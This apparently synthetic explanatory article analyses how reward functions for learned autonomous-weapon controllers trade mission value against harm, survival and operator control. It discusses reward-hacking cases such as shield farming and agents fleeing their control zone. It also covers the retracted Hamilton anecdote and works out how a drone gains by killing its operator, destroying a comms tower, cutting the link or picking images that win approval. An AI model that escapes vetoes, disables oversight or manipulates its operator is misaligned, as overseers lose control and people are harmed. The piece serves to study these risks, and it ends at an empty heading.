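# Conflicting Goals in the Reward Design of Autonomous Weapons

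## Learned weapon controllers and the goals they are rewarded for

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Engineers can write its rules by hand or have a program learn them, usually through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, mostly in a simulator, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts settles on the actions that bring the highest total. A controller trained this way may steer an aircraft, choose which incoming drone to shoot at, or decide when to fire.

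That one number has to represent everything the designers care about. They want the aircraft to destroy its target, come back, spare friendly forces and civilians, stay inside its assigned area and obey its operator. Often no single action is best for all of these goals. Which goal is then compromised, and by how much, depends on how the designers turned the goals into numbers long before the situation arose.

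### Agent, policy and reward

The agent is the program being trained. At each step it receives an observation (such as its own speed and height and the bearing of another aircraft), takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. The reward function is the formula that calculates this reward, and the policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

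Training alternates between acting and adjusting. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of drones that catch other drones, describes the cycle. In a rollout the agent acts and collects rewards; the algorithm then uses that record to update the policy, and the next rollout starts from the updated version. What the algorithm tries to raise is the total reward over a whole run,

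G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

or, strictly, the expected value of that total, meaning its average over all the ways the run might go.

A rare disaster can have little effect on an average reward. Dharna and colleagues observe that people who decide under risk often give extra weight to the worst case, whereas reinforcement learning favours the behaviour with the higher expected total reward, even if that leaves little margin when things go badly. The algorithm also has only the reward number to learn from. A designer may assume that the aircraft will not fire through its own side's formation, but that assumption has no effect on training unless it is represented by a term in the reward function or a limit outside it.

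### The usual subgoals

A reward function for a weapon controller normally has several reward terms, each standing for one subgoal. The usual subgoals are these:

- Hitting the target or winning the fight. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, has terms for the outcome of each missile and for the final win or loss.
- Surviving. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), which sets out to balance mission completion with survivability, the drone loses reward when a threat can detect it.
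- Saving ammunition and fuel, and staying hidden. *BVR Sim* charges for missile launches and for duplicate launches.
- Staying within bounds, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of the permitted area.
- Protecting a place. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) scores its agent purely on damage to the zones it defends.
- Sparing friendly forces, civilians and bystanders. *BVR Sim* lists no such term, which is unsurprising in a simulated fight between aircraft.
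- Obeying the operator, including the operator veto, a human's power to refuse an attack that the system proposes.

*BVR Sim* uses a weighted sum of its reward terms, the simplest of several ways to combine goals. The simulator can show each term separately for diagnosis, but the terms overlap. An aircraft that is shot down may lose reward under the terms for missile evasion, survival and the final result, so no single weight shows how much reward is lost when an aircraft is shot down.

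### Trade-offs, shaping and omissions

Designers sometimes want two things that a situation does not allow together. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) gives the example of a fighter pilot who must weigh resource consumption, careful use of sensors to avoid detection, and risk in general. A better formula cannot remove such a conflict, so somebody has to decide how much of one subgoal the agent will give up for a unit of another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a review of reward functions for self-driving cars, points out that giving something up can be the right outcome. The harm comes from setting the weights wrongly. If fuel and collisions are both weighted correctly, saving fuel should have a negligible effect on the number of collisions.

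Designers can create other conflicts themselves by rewarding progress as well as victory. Victory comes only at the end of an air fight, and an agent that begins by flying more or less at random may rarely achieve it. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) reports that training on the final result alone often explores very inefficiently and becomes unstable, and gives this as the reason for adding intermediate rewards. Such rewards for progress are called shaping rewards. Nobody wants the progress for its own sake, and if the agent can collect the reward without getting closer to the final goal, it may well learn to do so. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained on the running score of the dungeon game NetHack, which camped on the early levels and killed monsters instead of going after the amulet that wins the game. Of the 19 papers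 on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used shaping. One penalised changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

There is a known way to shape safely. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999: a shaping reward of the form

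F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged. Here φ is any score of how promising a situation is, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks rewards the later they come. With γ equal to 1 the reason is easy to see. The payments along a run add up to φ at the end minus φ at the start, whatever happened in between, so a detour or a circle earns nothing; and if φ has the same value at every ending, the shaping cannot favour one policy over another. The navigation reward in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* has roughly this shape. The drone gains for every metre it closes on its destination and loses as much for every metre it drifts back. Had the formula paid for closing and charged nothing for drifting back, flying in circles would have paid for ever.

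*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) favours avoiding most reward shaping when training agents to defend computer networks. It finds that dense, heavily engineered rewards can "impose arbitrary trade-offs" and recommends a few rewards tied directly to the goal. Whether a weapon designer can take this advice seems to depend on where the task starts. A network begins each run uncompromised, so the defending agent's goal is already met and it can learn from every lapse. The same is true of an air-defence battery that guards a city against drones. An attacking aircraft starts with its goal unmet and, without shaping, must succeed by chance before it has anything to learn from.

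When a goal is left out of the reward entirely, the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the reward counts. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* is zero if no drone hits a protected zone, and otherwise falls with the explosive power of each drone that gets through and the value of what it hits. It has no term for where wreckage lands, although *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* warns that projectiles and collisions risk uncontrolled crashes and debris, which is why its own drone carries a net. The omission does no harm in a simulation of target choice, but over a real street the same policy would have no reason to prefer the shot whose debris falls on empty ground.

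### A penalty is a price

Suppose a controller earns +10 for destroying a target, −15 for harming a protected person (a civilian, say, or a medic) and nothing for holding fire. The designer chose the larger number for the harm because the designer meant to forbid it. Let p be the chance that an attack, which is otherwise certain to succeed, also harms such a person. The expected reward for attacking is

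10 − 15p

and this is above zero whenever p is below two thirds. At p = 0.6 the attack is worth +1 on average and holding fire is worth 0, so a well-trained agent attacks. No step in the program need compute p and compare it with two thirds. Policies that attack in such situations simply collect more reward over many runs than policies that hold fire, and training favours them for it.

With a penalty of size K, the agent attacks whenever p is below 10/K. A penalty of −1000 lowers that threshold to 1 per cent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Raising the value of the target raises the threshold. If somebody raises the value to +20, perhaps because the agent seemed to attack too rarely in tests, and leaves the penalty at −15, then 20 − 15p is positive even at p = 1, and the agent attacks even when harm is certain.

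Knox and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into a test for published reward functions. Take a safe option and a gamble that can end well or badly, and find the probability q of a good ending at which the reward function rates the two as equal:

G(safe) = q · G(good) + (1 − q) · G(bad)

They call this the indifference point. In the weapon example, a clean hit is worth 10 and a hit with harm is worth 10 − 15 = −5. The equation is then 0 = 10q − 5(1 − q), so q = 1/3 and the tolerated chance of harm is two thirds, as before.

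For a car, the safe option is to stay parked, the good outcome is to arrive and the bad outcome is to crash halfway. The calculation was possible for nine of the reward functions, and seven of them scored a certain crash above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have scored a policy above staying parked if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The benchmark is rough, and one of the nine came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less. Even so, it is hard to believe that the other designers reached these figures by considering how bad a collision is. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive in a way that satisfied them, which does not establish how heavily to penalize a crash.

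A reasonable argument for low penalties is that an agent penalized heavily for every crash while it still drives badly may learn to stay parked. A weapon controller under a penalty of −1000 may likewise learn never to fire. Knox and colleagues reply that the true penalty should stay fixed and that any leniency should be temporary shaping, in which the weight on collisions starts low and rises to its true value as the policy improves.

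### Wrong prices and exploited flaws

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues sort it into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent does something that is valid under the scoring rules but useless for the underlying purpose. In the second, the scoring may be reasonable, but a glitch or gap in the environment lets the agent skip the task.

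In simulated battles in the computer game StarCraft II, agents exploited flaws in both the reward and the environment. Researchers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy units could regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down repeatedly instead of destroying the units. In other runs, the rewards rose steadily and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they looked at the behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the zone in which they had control, where the game's built-in program took over their units and fought for them. The researchers fixed the boundary and left the reward unchanged.

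A wrong weight in the reward doesn't fit neatly into either case. The agent that attacks at p = 0.6 hasn't found a trick, but read literally, its behaviour still belongs with the flawed reward signals. It would also meet the formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises as saying that a reward function is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. Still, wrong weights and shield farming seem worth separating because they need different repairs. With a wrong weight, the agent delivers too much of something the designers want at the expense of something else, so they need to change a number. Shield farming delivers nothing anybody wanted, and no positive weight on damage would have fixed it, because the term measured the wrong thing. Designers can sometimes prevent such behaviour in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning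 Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its success reward only when a missile brings the opponent down, and gives nothing for ramming.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared the kinds of error directly. They trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks, then scored them on the intended reward. Five of the nine faults led to worse scores, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly once the model passed a certain size. In one task, models controlling cars at a motorway junction earned reward for average speed. A small model merged the cars into the traffic, but larger models stopped them on the ramp so that everyone else could drive faster. Four of the nine faults were wrong weights on the right goals, and only one of these was among the five (another, in the plane-shooting game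 River Raid, did damage after longer training). Four cases are far too few to conclude that wrong weights are the milder fault. The dependence on size is more worrying, because a reward that looks sound when a weak agent trains on it may fail with a stronger one. In River Raid, some agents that earned reward for staying alive while shooting little also exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on.

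### Where learned controllers are in use

Public knowledge of reinforcement learning in weapons comes from simulation research and experimental flights. Gorton and colleagues, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tabulated 24 groups of studies on learned air-combat behaviour. Nineteen use reinforcement learning. About half of all the studies include weapons, and most aim to improve the simulated opponents that pilots train against. The survey also covers the move from simulation to a real aircraft. In 2020 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a simulated dogfighting contest in which the winning agent beat a human pilot. Developers in the same programme later loaded an agent into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and flew it against simulated adversaries.

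AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced flight tests of an AI agent controlling a converted fleet F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent made 27 intercepts of a live jet over eight X-62A flights, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* adds that a human safety pilot is aboard on all the test flights. However, an "AI agent" in an announcement was not necessarily trained with reinforcement learning, and the name of DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, does not indicate the training method.

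Unlike a learned controller, a trained target recogniser takes no actions and does not weigh survival against a hit. It usually comes from supervised learning, in which engineers show a program many images with the correct labels and adjust it until its answers match. The machine vision on drones used in Ukraine is largely of this kind. A weapon can contain both, in which case the recogniser estimates how likely it is that the vehicle below is a military truck and not an ambulance, and the controller's reward function determines what chance of error is acceptable when firing. Better recognition makes the estimate more accurate but does not change the acceptable chance of error.

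## Weights, limits, rankings and separate checks

Every weight in a reward function, including a fixed penalty for harm, sets how much of one goal can be traded for another. If that trade-off leads to bad behaviour, the designers can change the weight or the rule that combines the goals. Some trade-offs are possible only if they change the rule.

### Three policies

Before the goals are combined, their rewards form a vector, a list with one number for each goal. Gorton and colleagues describe a version of the learning problem in which the agent receives such a list at every step. Adding up these lists over a run and averaging the totals over many runs gives each policy one score per goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that these scores do not settle which policy is best, because there may be no policy that scores highest on every goal. Somebody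 therefore has to add a rule for ranking the policies.

Suppose a weapon controller has three policies open to it. Policy A attacks freely, for a mission value of 10 and a harm of 4. Policy B attacks selectively, for a mission value of 4 and a harm of 2. Policy C holds fire and scores 0 on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, each policy gives the same result on every run, and the controller may also pick a policy at random before a run begins. The choice then depends on the rule:

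| Rule | Choice | Mission value | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight on harm below 2.5 | A | 10 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, weight on harm above 2.5 | C | 0 | 0 |
| Average harm of at most 2 | A in half the runs, C in the other half | 5 on average | 2 on average |
| Harm of at most 2 in every run | B | 4 | 2 |
| Harm ranked above mission value | C | 0 | 0 |
| Separate check that blocks harm above 2 | B or C, depending on the training | 4 or 0 | 2 or 0 |

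### Why a weighted sum skips the middle

With a weight w on harm, each policy scores

mission value − w × harm

which is 10 − 4w for A, 4 − 2w for B and 0 for C. The attraction of this rule is that it needs no new method. As *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes, it is equivalent to standard reinforcement learning with one summed reward.

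Policy A beats C when w is below 2.5. B beats A only when w is above 3 and beats C only when w is below 2, so no weight makes B win. At w = 2.5, A and C tie at 0 and B scores −1.

On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and mission value on the vertical axis, the straight line from C to A passes through a mission value of 5 at a harm of 2. B has a mission value of only 4 at that harm, so it lies below the line. A weighted sum always scores either A or C above a policy that lies below the line between them, so no weight selects B. If B were worth 6, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 2 and 3 would select it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case, in which no set of weights selects a policy where the curve of best available trade-offs bends inwards.

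Tossing a coin between A and C gives the same average harm as B and more mission value, so B is worse on average. But a commander who has to answer for each run separately has good reason to prefer B, because half of the coin-toss runs would cause a harm of 4.

A small change in the weight can switch the agent from one extreme to the other. At a weight of 2.4, the agent attacks freely. If the designers see too much harm and raise the weight to 2.6, the next agent never fires. Searching between the two values for a moderate setting won't help, because at exactly 2.5 every mixture of A and C earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor a moderate one. At 2.49, A earns only 0.04 more than C, so luck in training could easily decide which extreme emerges.

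An inert agent may therefore have learned exactly the behavior the reward function favors. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually, which helps an agent that froze because it was still a poor driver. It doesn't help here, because holding fire is the best policy at the penalty's final weight.

Raising the weight on harm changes behavior most abruptly when every run poses the same dilemma. An agent that meets many kinds of situation has a threshold in each. An attack worth 10 with a harm of 1 adds to the agent's reward until the weight reaches 10, while an attack worth 10 with a harm of 4 does so only until the weight reaches 2.5. As the designers raise the weight, the agent gives up a few attacks at a time and total harm falls in small steps. The totals alone can make the weight's effect look gradual, but in a situation like the one with A, B and C the agent still jumps from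 one extreme to the other.

### Limits on harm

In a constrained decision problem, the designers set a limit instead of a weight. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines it as maximising the expected value of one score while keeping the expected values of the others within bounds. With a limit of 2 on average harm, the controller does best by playing A half the time and C half the time, for an average mission value of 5. Playing A more often would exceed the limit, and always playing B would reach the limit with a mission value of only 4.

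A common way to solve such problems uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. This is a weight on harm that the algorithm adjusts as it goes, and the agent trains on

mission value − λ × (harm − 2)

The algorithm raises λ when harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below. In the example, λ starts at 0, so the agent plays A. Harm is too high, and λ rises past 2.5. The agent then switches to C, which brings harm below the limit, and λ falls until A scores higher again. Over a long period of training, the agent uses each policy half the time, and average harm is 2. But engineers who save only the last version get one policy or the other, so their agent is either reckless or inert, as before. To get the solution, they must keep both policies and choose between them at random with equal probability, or train a single policy that randomises.

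The final value of λ, around 2.5, is the mission value gained by allowing one more unit of average harm. If the designers raised the limit by one unit, to 3, the controller could play A three-quarters of the time, and the mission value would rise by 2.5, to 7.5. People who set a limit to avoid weighing harm against mission value have still chosen a weight implicitly, and they can read it from λ afterwards.

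A penalty can also apply only above the limit. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* covers a penalised form of safety-constrained learning. If the penalty in the example is K for each unit of average harm above 2, the best answer is the same half-and-half mixture for every K over 2.5, so designers get the same result whether they choose 3 or 300.

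A limit on every run rules out the coin toss, because the harm is 4 whenever the controller draws A. Policy B is the best that remains. No rule that uses only average scores can make this distinction, because B and the coin toss have the same average harm. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that objectives built from expected rewards cannot capture anything about the distribution of results beyond its mean.

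Limits on every run are harder to keep, however. Where results are uncertain, almost any attack has some chance of exceeding the limit, so a strict limit would allow only C. The designers would probably have to limit the chance of exceeding it instead. The agent must also keep track of the harm it has already done. It may accept a further harm of 1 if it has done 1 so far, but must stop if it has done 2, even if the scene in front of it is the same.

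### Ranked goals

When goals are ranked (a lexicographic order), a lower goal counts only between options that tie on every higher one. If harm ranks first, C is the best option because its harm is 0, and mission value doesn't affect the choice, whereas A is the best option if mission value ranks first.

In a small planning problem from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent at one starting point gives up a large reward on the right because going left is safer. At another starting point, both ways are equally dangerous, so it goes right and collects the reward. The good behaviour in the second case depends on an exact tie. A learned estimate of harm will hardly ever give two options the same figure, so the lower goal will hardly ever count. One answer is to allow each goal an acceptable shortfall, or slack, as in a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that Shakerinava and colleagues review.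 With a slack of 2 on harm, both B and C qualify, and B is chosen for its higher mission value. If the slack applies to average harm and the controller may randomise, the coin toss also qualifies and beats B, so the ranking becomes equivalent to the limit on average harm.

A weapon that ranks harm first may still fire if holding fire can also do harm. For an aircraft sent to attack, C does no harm that would count in its own harm score. But an air-defence battery that holds fire lets the missile through, and if the harm score includes the people underneath, holding fire may rank last. Shakerinava and colleagues mention Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a ranked scheme, and the highest of those laws also covers harm through inaction. Leaving inaction out of the harm score would make the ranking much easier to compute, but the ranking would be wrong for a defensive weapon.

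A very large weight on harm works much like a ranking that puts harm first. For A, B and C alone, any weight above 3 gives the same order as the ranking, with C first, then B, then A. Once the controller can randomise, no fixed weight matches the ranking in every case. Suppose the controller plays A with probability 0.5001 and C otherwise. Average harm is then 2.0004 and average mission value is 5.001. The ranking still puts B ahead, because B's harm is 2. B's mission value is 1.001 lower than the mixture's, so a weighted sum puts B ahead only if the weight is above 1.001 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,500. As the probability of playing A falls towards 0.5, the required weight grows without limit.

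Designers who improvise a ranking inside a single reward can also reverse it by mistake. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a system to generate research ideas, scores each idea on a checklist of nine items, five of them primary. An idea that meets at least four primary items earns reward for its primary items only; any other idea earns reward for every item it meets. This rule is meant to keep the secondary items from diluting the signal. But under the formula as printed, at one point per item, an idea that meets all five primary items earns 5 points, while an idea that meets only three of them plus all four secondary items earns 7.

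### A separate check on actions

A separate check operates outside the learned policy and blocks certain actions. For agents that defend computer networks, Hicks and colleagues recommend a simple form in which engineers mask invalid actions so that the agent cannot select them. Engineers can write preconditions for each action to determine which ones to mask. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking for realism and faster learning, but a designer can also use it to block harmful actions. Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" for weapons also operates outside the policy, as do the safety limits on learned controllers in flight tests.

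Suppose the check blocks any policy with a predicted harm above 2. If it is in place during training, A is never available, and an agent rewarded for mission value alone learns B. If the engineers add the check after training, the policy keeps selecting A and the check keeps blocking it. If the system holds fire whenever A is blocked, the outcome is C. The same check and reward can therefore produce either a selective weapon or an inert one.

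When an agent trains with the check in place, the check may underestimate harm in some scenes, so that A gets through and earns 10 instead of 4. Training would then favour behaviour that leads to such scenes, just as it favoured exploiting simulator bugs in other tasks. It seems wise to keep a harm term in the reward even when a check exists, because the agent then has less to gain from the check's mistakes. Some teams instead split the goals among several policies and have another program choose between them, and that program then contains the exchange rate between the goals.

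### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Weights, limits and rankings determine which policy is best. Shaping rewards are supposed to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. They fail most simply when the agent gets +1 for each step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away. An agent that steps forward and back, or flies in a circle, then collects half a point per step for as long as the run lasts. After 200 steps it has collected as much as a goal worth 100 would give it, and reaching the goal would only stop these rewards. A discount factor limits the total but doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth for ever is worth about 50, so an agent close to the goal would still go to it if it were worth 100, but not if it were worth 40.

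In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. They rewarded it for driving towards the target but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping is safe if the added reward is γφ(s′) − φ(s), the change in the score φ of how promising the situation is. The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. Adding the shaping reward changes this to

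Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − φ(s)

because every later value of φ enters once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains, φ(s), is the same for every action the agent could take in s, so the best action is still the best. (Without discounting, φ must also be zero at the end of the run.)

Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If forward steps earn a bonus of 3, one step forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = +1, so the agent does better by repeating these two steps than by heading for the goal. If backward steps also lose 3, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping. Klassen adds that the identity behind this result holds for every policy, not only the best one, so an agent that ends training slightly short of the best policy for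 the shaped reward is equally close to the best policy for the original.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. An improvised bonus won't necessarily do damage in a given simulator, however. *Reward Shaping*, an online text on the theorem, explains that the 1999 proof relied on an assumption about how situations can follow one another, and that Jenner and colleagues established a similar result in 2022 under weaker assumptions.

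It is less certain that safe shaping also speeds up learning. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, but the results were much less sensitive to the scale of the safe terms. For a weapon designer that may be the greater benefit, since the size of an ordinary shaping term is another weight that could be set wrongly.

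*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, extends the study of shaping to vectors of rewards. In the example, safe shaping of the mission term changes the mission value of A, B and C by the same amount, so each rule gives the same choice as before. Safe shaping of the harm term may shift all the harm scores, and a limit of 2 must then shift by the same amount. The theorem holds for bad objectives as well as good ones, so if the weights favour A, they still favour A after safe shaping.

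### Can one number express several goals?

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, argues that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew and colleagues quote its claim that a single reward number can represent weighted combinations of goals, as well as a preference for or against risk. Silver and his colleagues regard methods for several goals as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector of length one. They accept that one number can represent a weighted sum, but object that it cannot represent rankings or trade-offs like B.

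Skalse and Abate proved much of this objection. They showed that if a single reward reproduces the order that a rule gives to policies based on their average scores on several goals, then some weighted sum of those goals reproduces it too. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce a ranking of goals or a limit on average harm, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

Skalse and Abate's theorem requires the single reward to reproduce the whole order of policies, from best to worst. If a chosen policy only has to come out best, a suitable reward exists for any policy that follows fixed rules without randomising or using memory. A designer who wants B could reward the agent for each action B would take. But she would have to know B already, which would leave the agent little to learn. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training in complex settings rarely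 finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

The theorem also assumes a Markovian reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. Without that restriction, a single reward can express more preferences. For example, if the controller is penalized for the square of its total harm in a run, the scores become 10 − 16w for A, 4 − 4w for B and 0 for C, and B wins at every weight between 0.5 and 1. But the fourth unit of harm now adds seven times the penalty of the first, so the controller must keep a running total and observe it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes single rewards but accepts that having several drives does not rule them out, since weightings that vary with context can become part of the situation the agent observes. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax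 and semantics of goals*, point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that augments the agent's decisions in a similar way, to serve goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

The same distinction resolves most of the disagreement about risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that a Markovian reward cannot in general give this preference to an agent that maximises total reward. Silver and his co-authors are right only if the agent can observe its running total.

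A single reward can also fail to capture an instruction about what the agent could do, rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". Similarly, a weapon designer might want the operator always to be able to call off an attack. For any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses such an order, but no ordinary reward does so in every environment, because which positions still allow a return depends on how the environment works. A reward written for the simulator could therefore permit positions from which nobody can recall the weapon over real terrain.

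Other researchers have asked which preferences a single number can represent. According to Abel and Ho's summary, Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a Markovian reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences obey the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about timing. Ranked goals and average limits both violate one of the four standard axioms.

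Ranked goals violate continuity, the axiom that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe option. This rules out the equally good gamble that continuity requires, so these preferences need two numbers, with the second compared only when the first are tied.

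A limit on average harm breaks independence, the axiom that a preference between two options should survive mixing each with the same third option. Under a limit of 2, B is better than A because A is over the limit. Mixing each half and half with C reverses this preference, because the mixture with A has an average harm of exactly 2, which the limit allows, and a mission value of 5, while the mixture with B has a mission value of only 2. Shakerinava and colleagues report that ranked problems keep many convenient properties of single-reward problems that constrained problems lose, and the failure of independence may be part of the reason.

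Giving up continuity would work badly for weapons, although it sounds right. If any chance of killing a bystander outweighs every military gain, the only permissible attacks are those with no such chance, and there are few of them. Anyone who permits attacks with a small risk has accepted an exchange rate between bystander deaths and military gains, or a limit from which one can be calculated.

Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument holds whether or not one accepts the axioms. The engineers who train an agent are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for its use. If training produces a set of policies instead of one, the people who are responsible can compare the trade-offs, choose a policy, and switch to another after an incident without retraining. With a single summed reward, they cannot easily find out which goal the agent traded away. The policies they can choose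 from depend on how the engineers build the set. *LEMUR* (2026), which describes a growing body of work against the single reward, notes that only some methods find policies that weighted sums cannot. If the engineers train one agent for each of a hundred weights, the set will contain A and C but not B, and the people choosing will not know that B was possible.

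## The 2023 story of the drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator was lowering its score. About ten days later he admitted that nobody had run such a simulation. But a badly chosen reward does create the incentive he described, and researchers had been working for years on ways to remove it.

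### What Hamilton said and what he withdrew

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. According to the Society's write-up, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), he warned that AI is easy to deceive and produces unexpected strategies. In his example, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. It earned points for destroying sites, and it attacked the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning them. Hamilton said his team then trained the drone to lose points for killing the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

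Snippets of the article went viral on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023). An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation and described Hamilton's comments as "anecdotal", which was confusing because an anecdote is normally about something that happened. On 2 June the Society added a correction to its article, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the Society, adding that the Air Force didn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Vice (2023) changed its story and headline twice in one morning. Tuquero's PolitiFact fact check, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*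 (2023), rated the claim false.

The War Zone pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base, where Hamilton commanded a group. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish who outside the military had devised the thought experiment. But Hamilton was the only source for the simulation and he retracted that account, so the story is not experimental evidence. His claim that the outcome is plausible can still be examined without relying on his account.

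### What escaping the veto is worth

Suppose a drone faces ten targets and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator vetoes three. If the drone obeys, it earns 70 points. If it escapes the vetoes and destroys all ten, it earns 100, which is 30 more than if it obeys. In Hamilton's account, the system "started realising" this, but training can lead a system to escape vetoes without any such insight, as long as runs in which the vetoes fail to arrive score higher.

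If the designers subtract 50 points for attacking the operator, an attack leaves the drone with 50 points. That is fewer than the 70 it gets for obeying, so training steers it away from attacking. Destroying the tower still earns 100. If the designers penalise that as well, the drone can still earn 100 by flying out of radio range or by firing before the answer arrives. Each penalty covers only one of these methods, and any method without a penalty still earns 30 points more than obeying.

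If the reward function deducts 10 points for the missile that hits the tower, the attempt is worth, on average, 30 points times its chance of success, minus 10. The drone therefore gains on average only if the attempt succeeds more than one time in three. With one veto instead of three, it would gain nothing even if the attempt always succeeded. The incentive grows with the number of refusals, so a drone that proposes many bad targets has the most to gain from silencing its operator.

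The underlying mistake is to award points for targets that the operator has refused. If the drone earns points only for the other seven, it gets 70 whether it destroys all ten or obeys. The designers then have to decide how to score a target when the operator never answers. If silence counts as consent, the drone can cut the link before the refusals arrive and collect 100 again. If only expressly approved targets earn points, the drone could lose all 70 when the link fails, so it has a reason to protect the tower. The drone could still exploit this rule, because turning the three refusals into approvals would earn it another 30 points. If it selects which images to send, it could learn to send the ones that lead the operator to approve.

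### Paying for obedience

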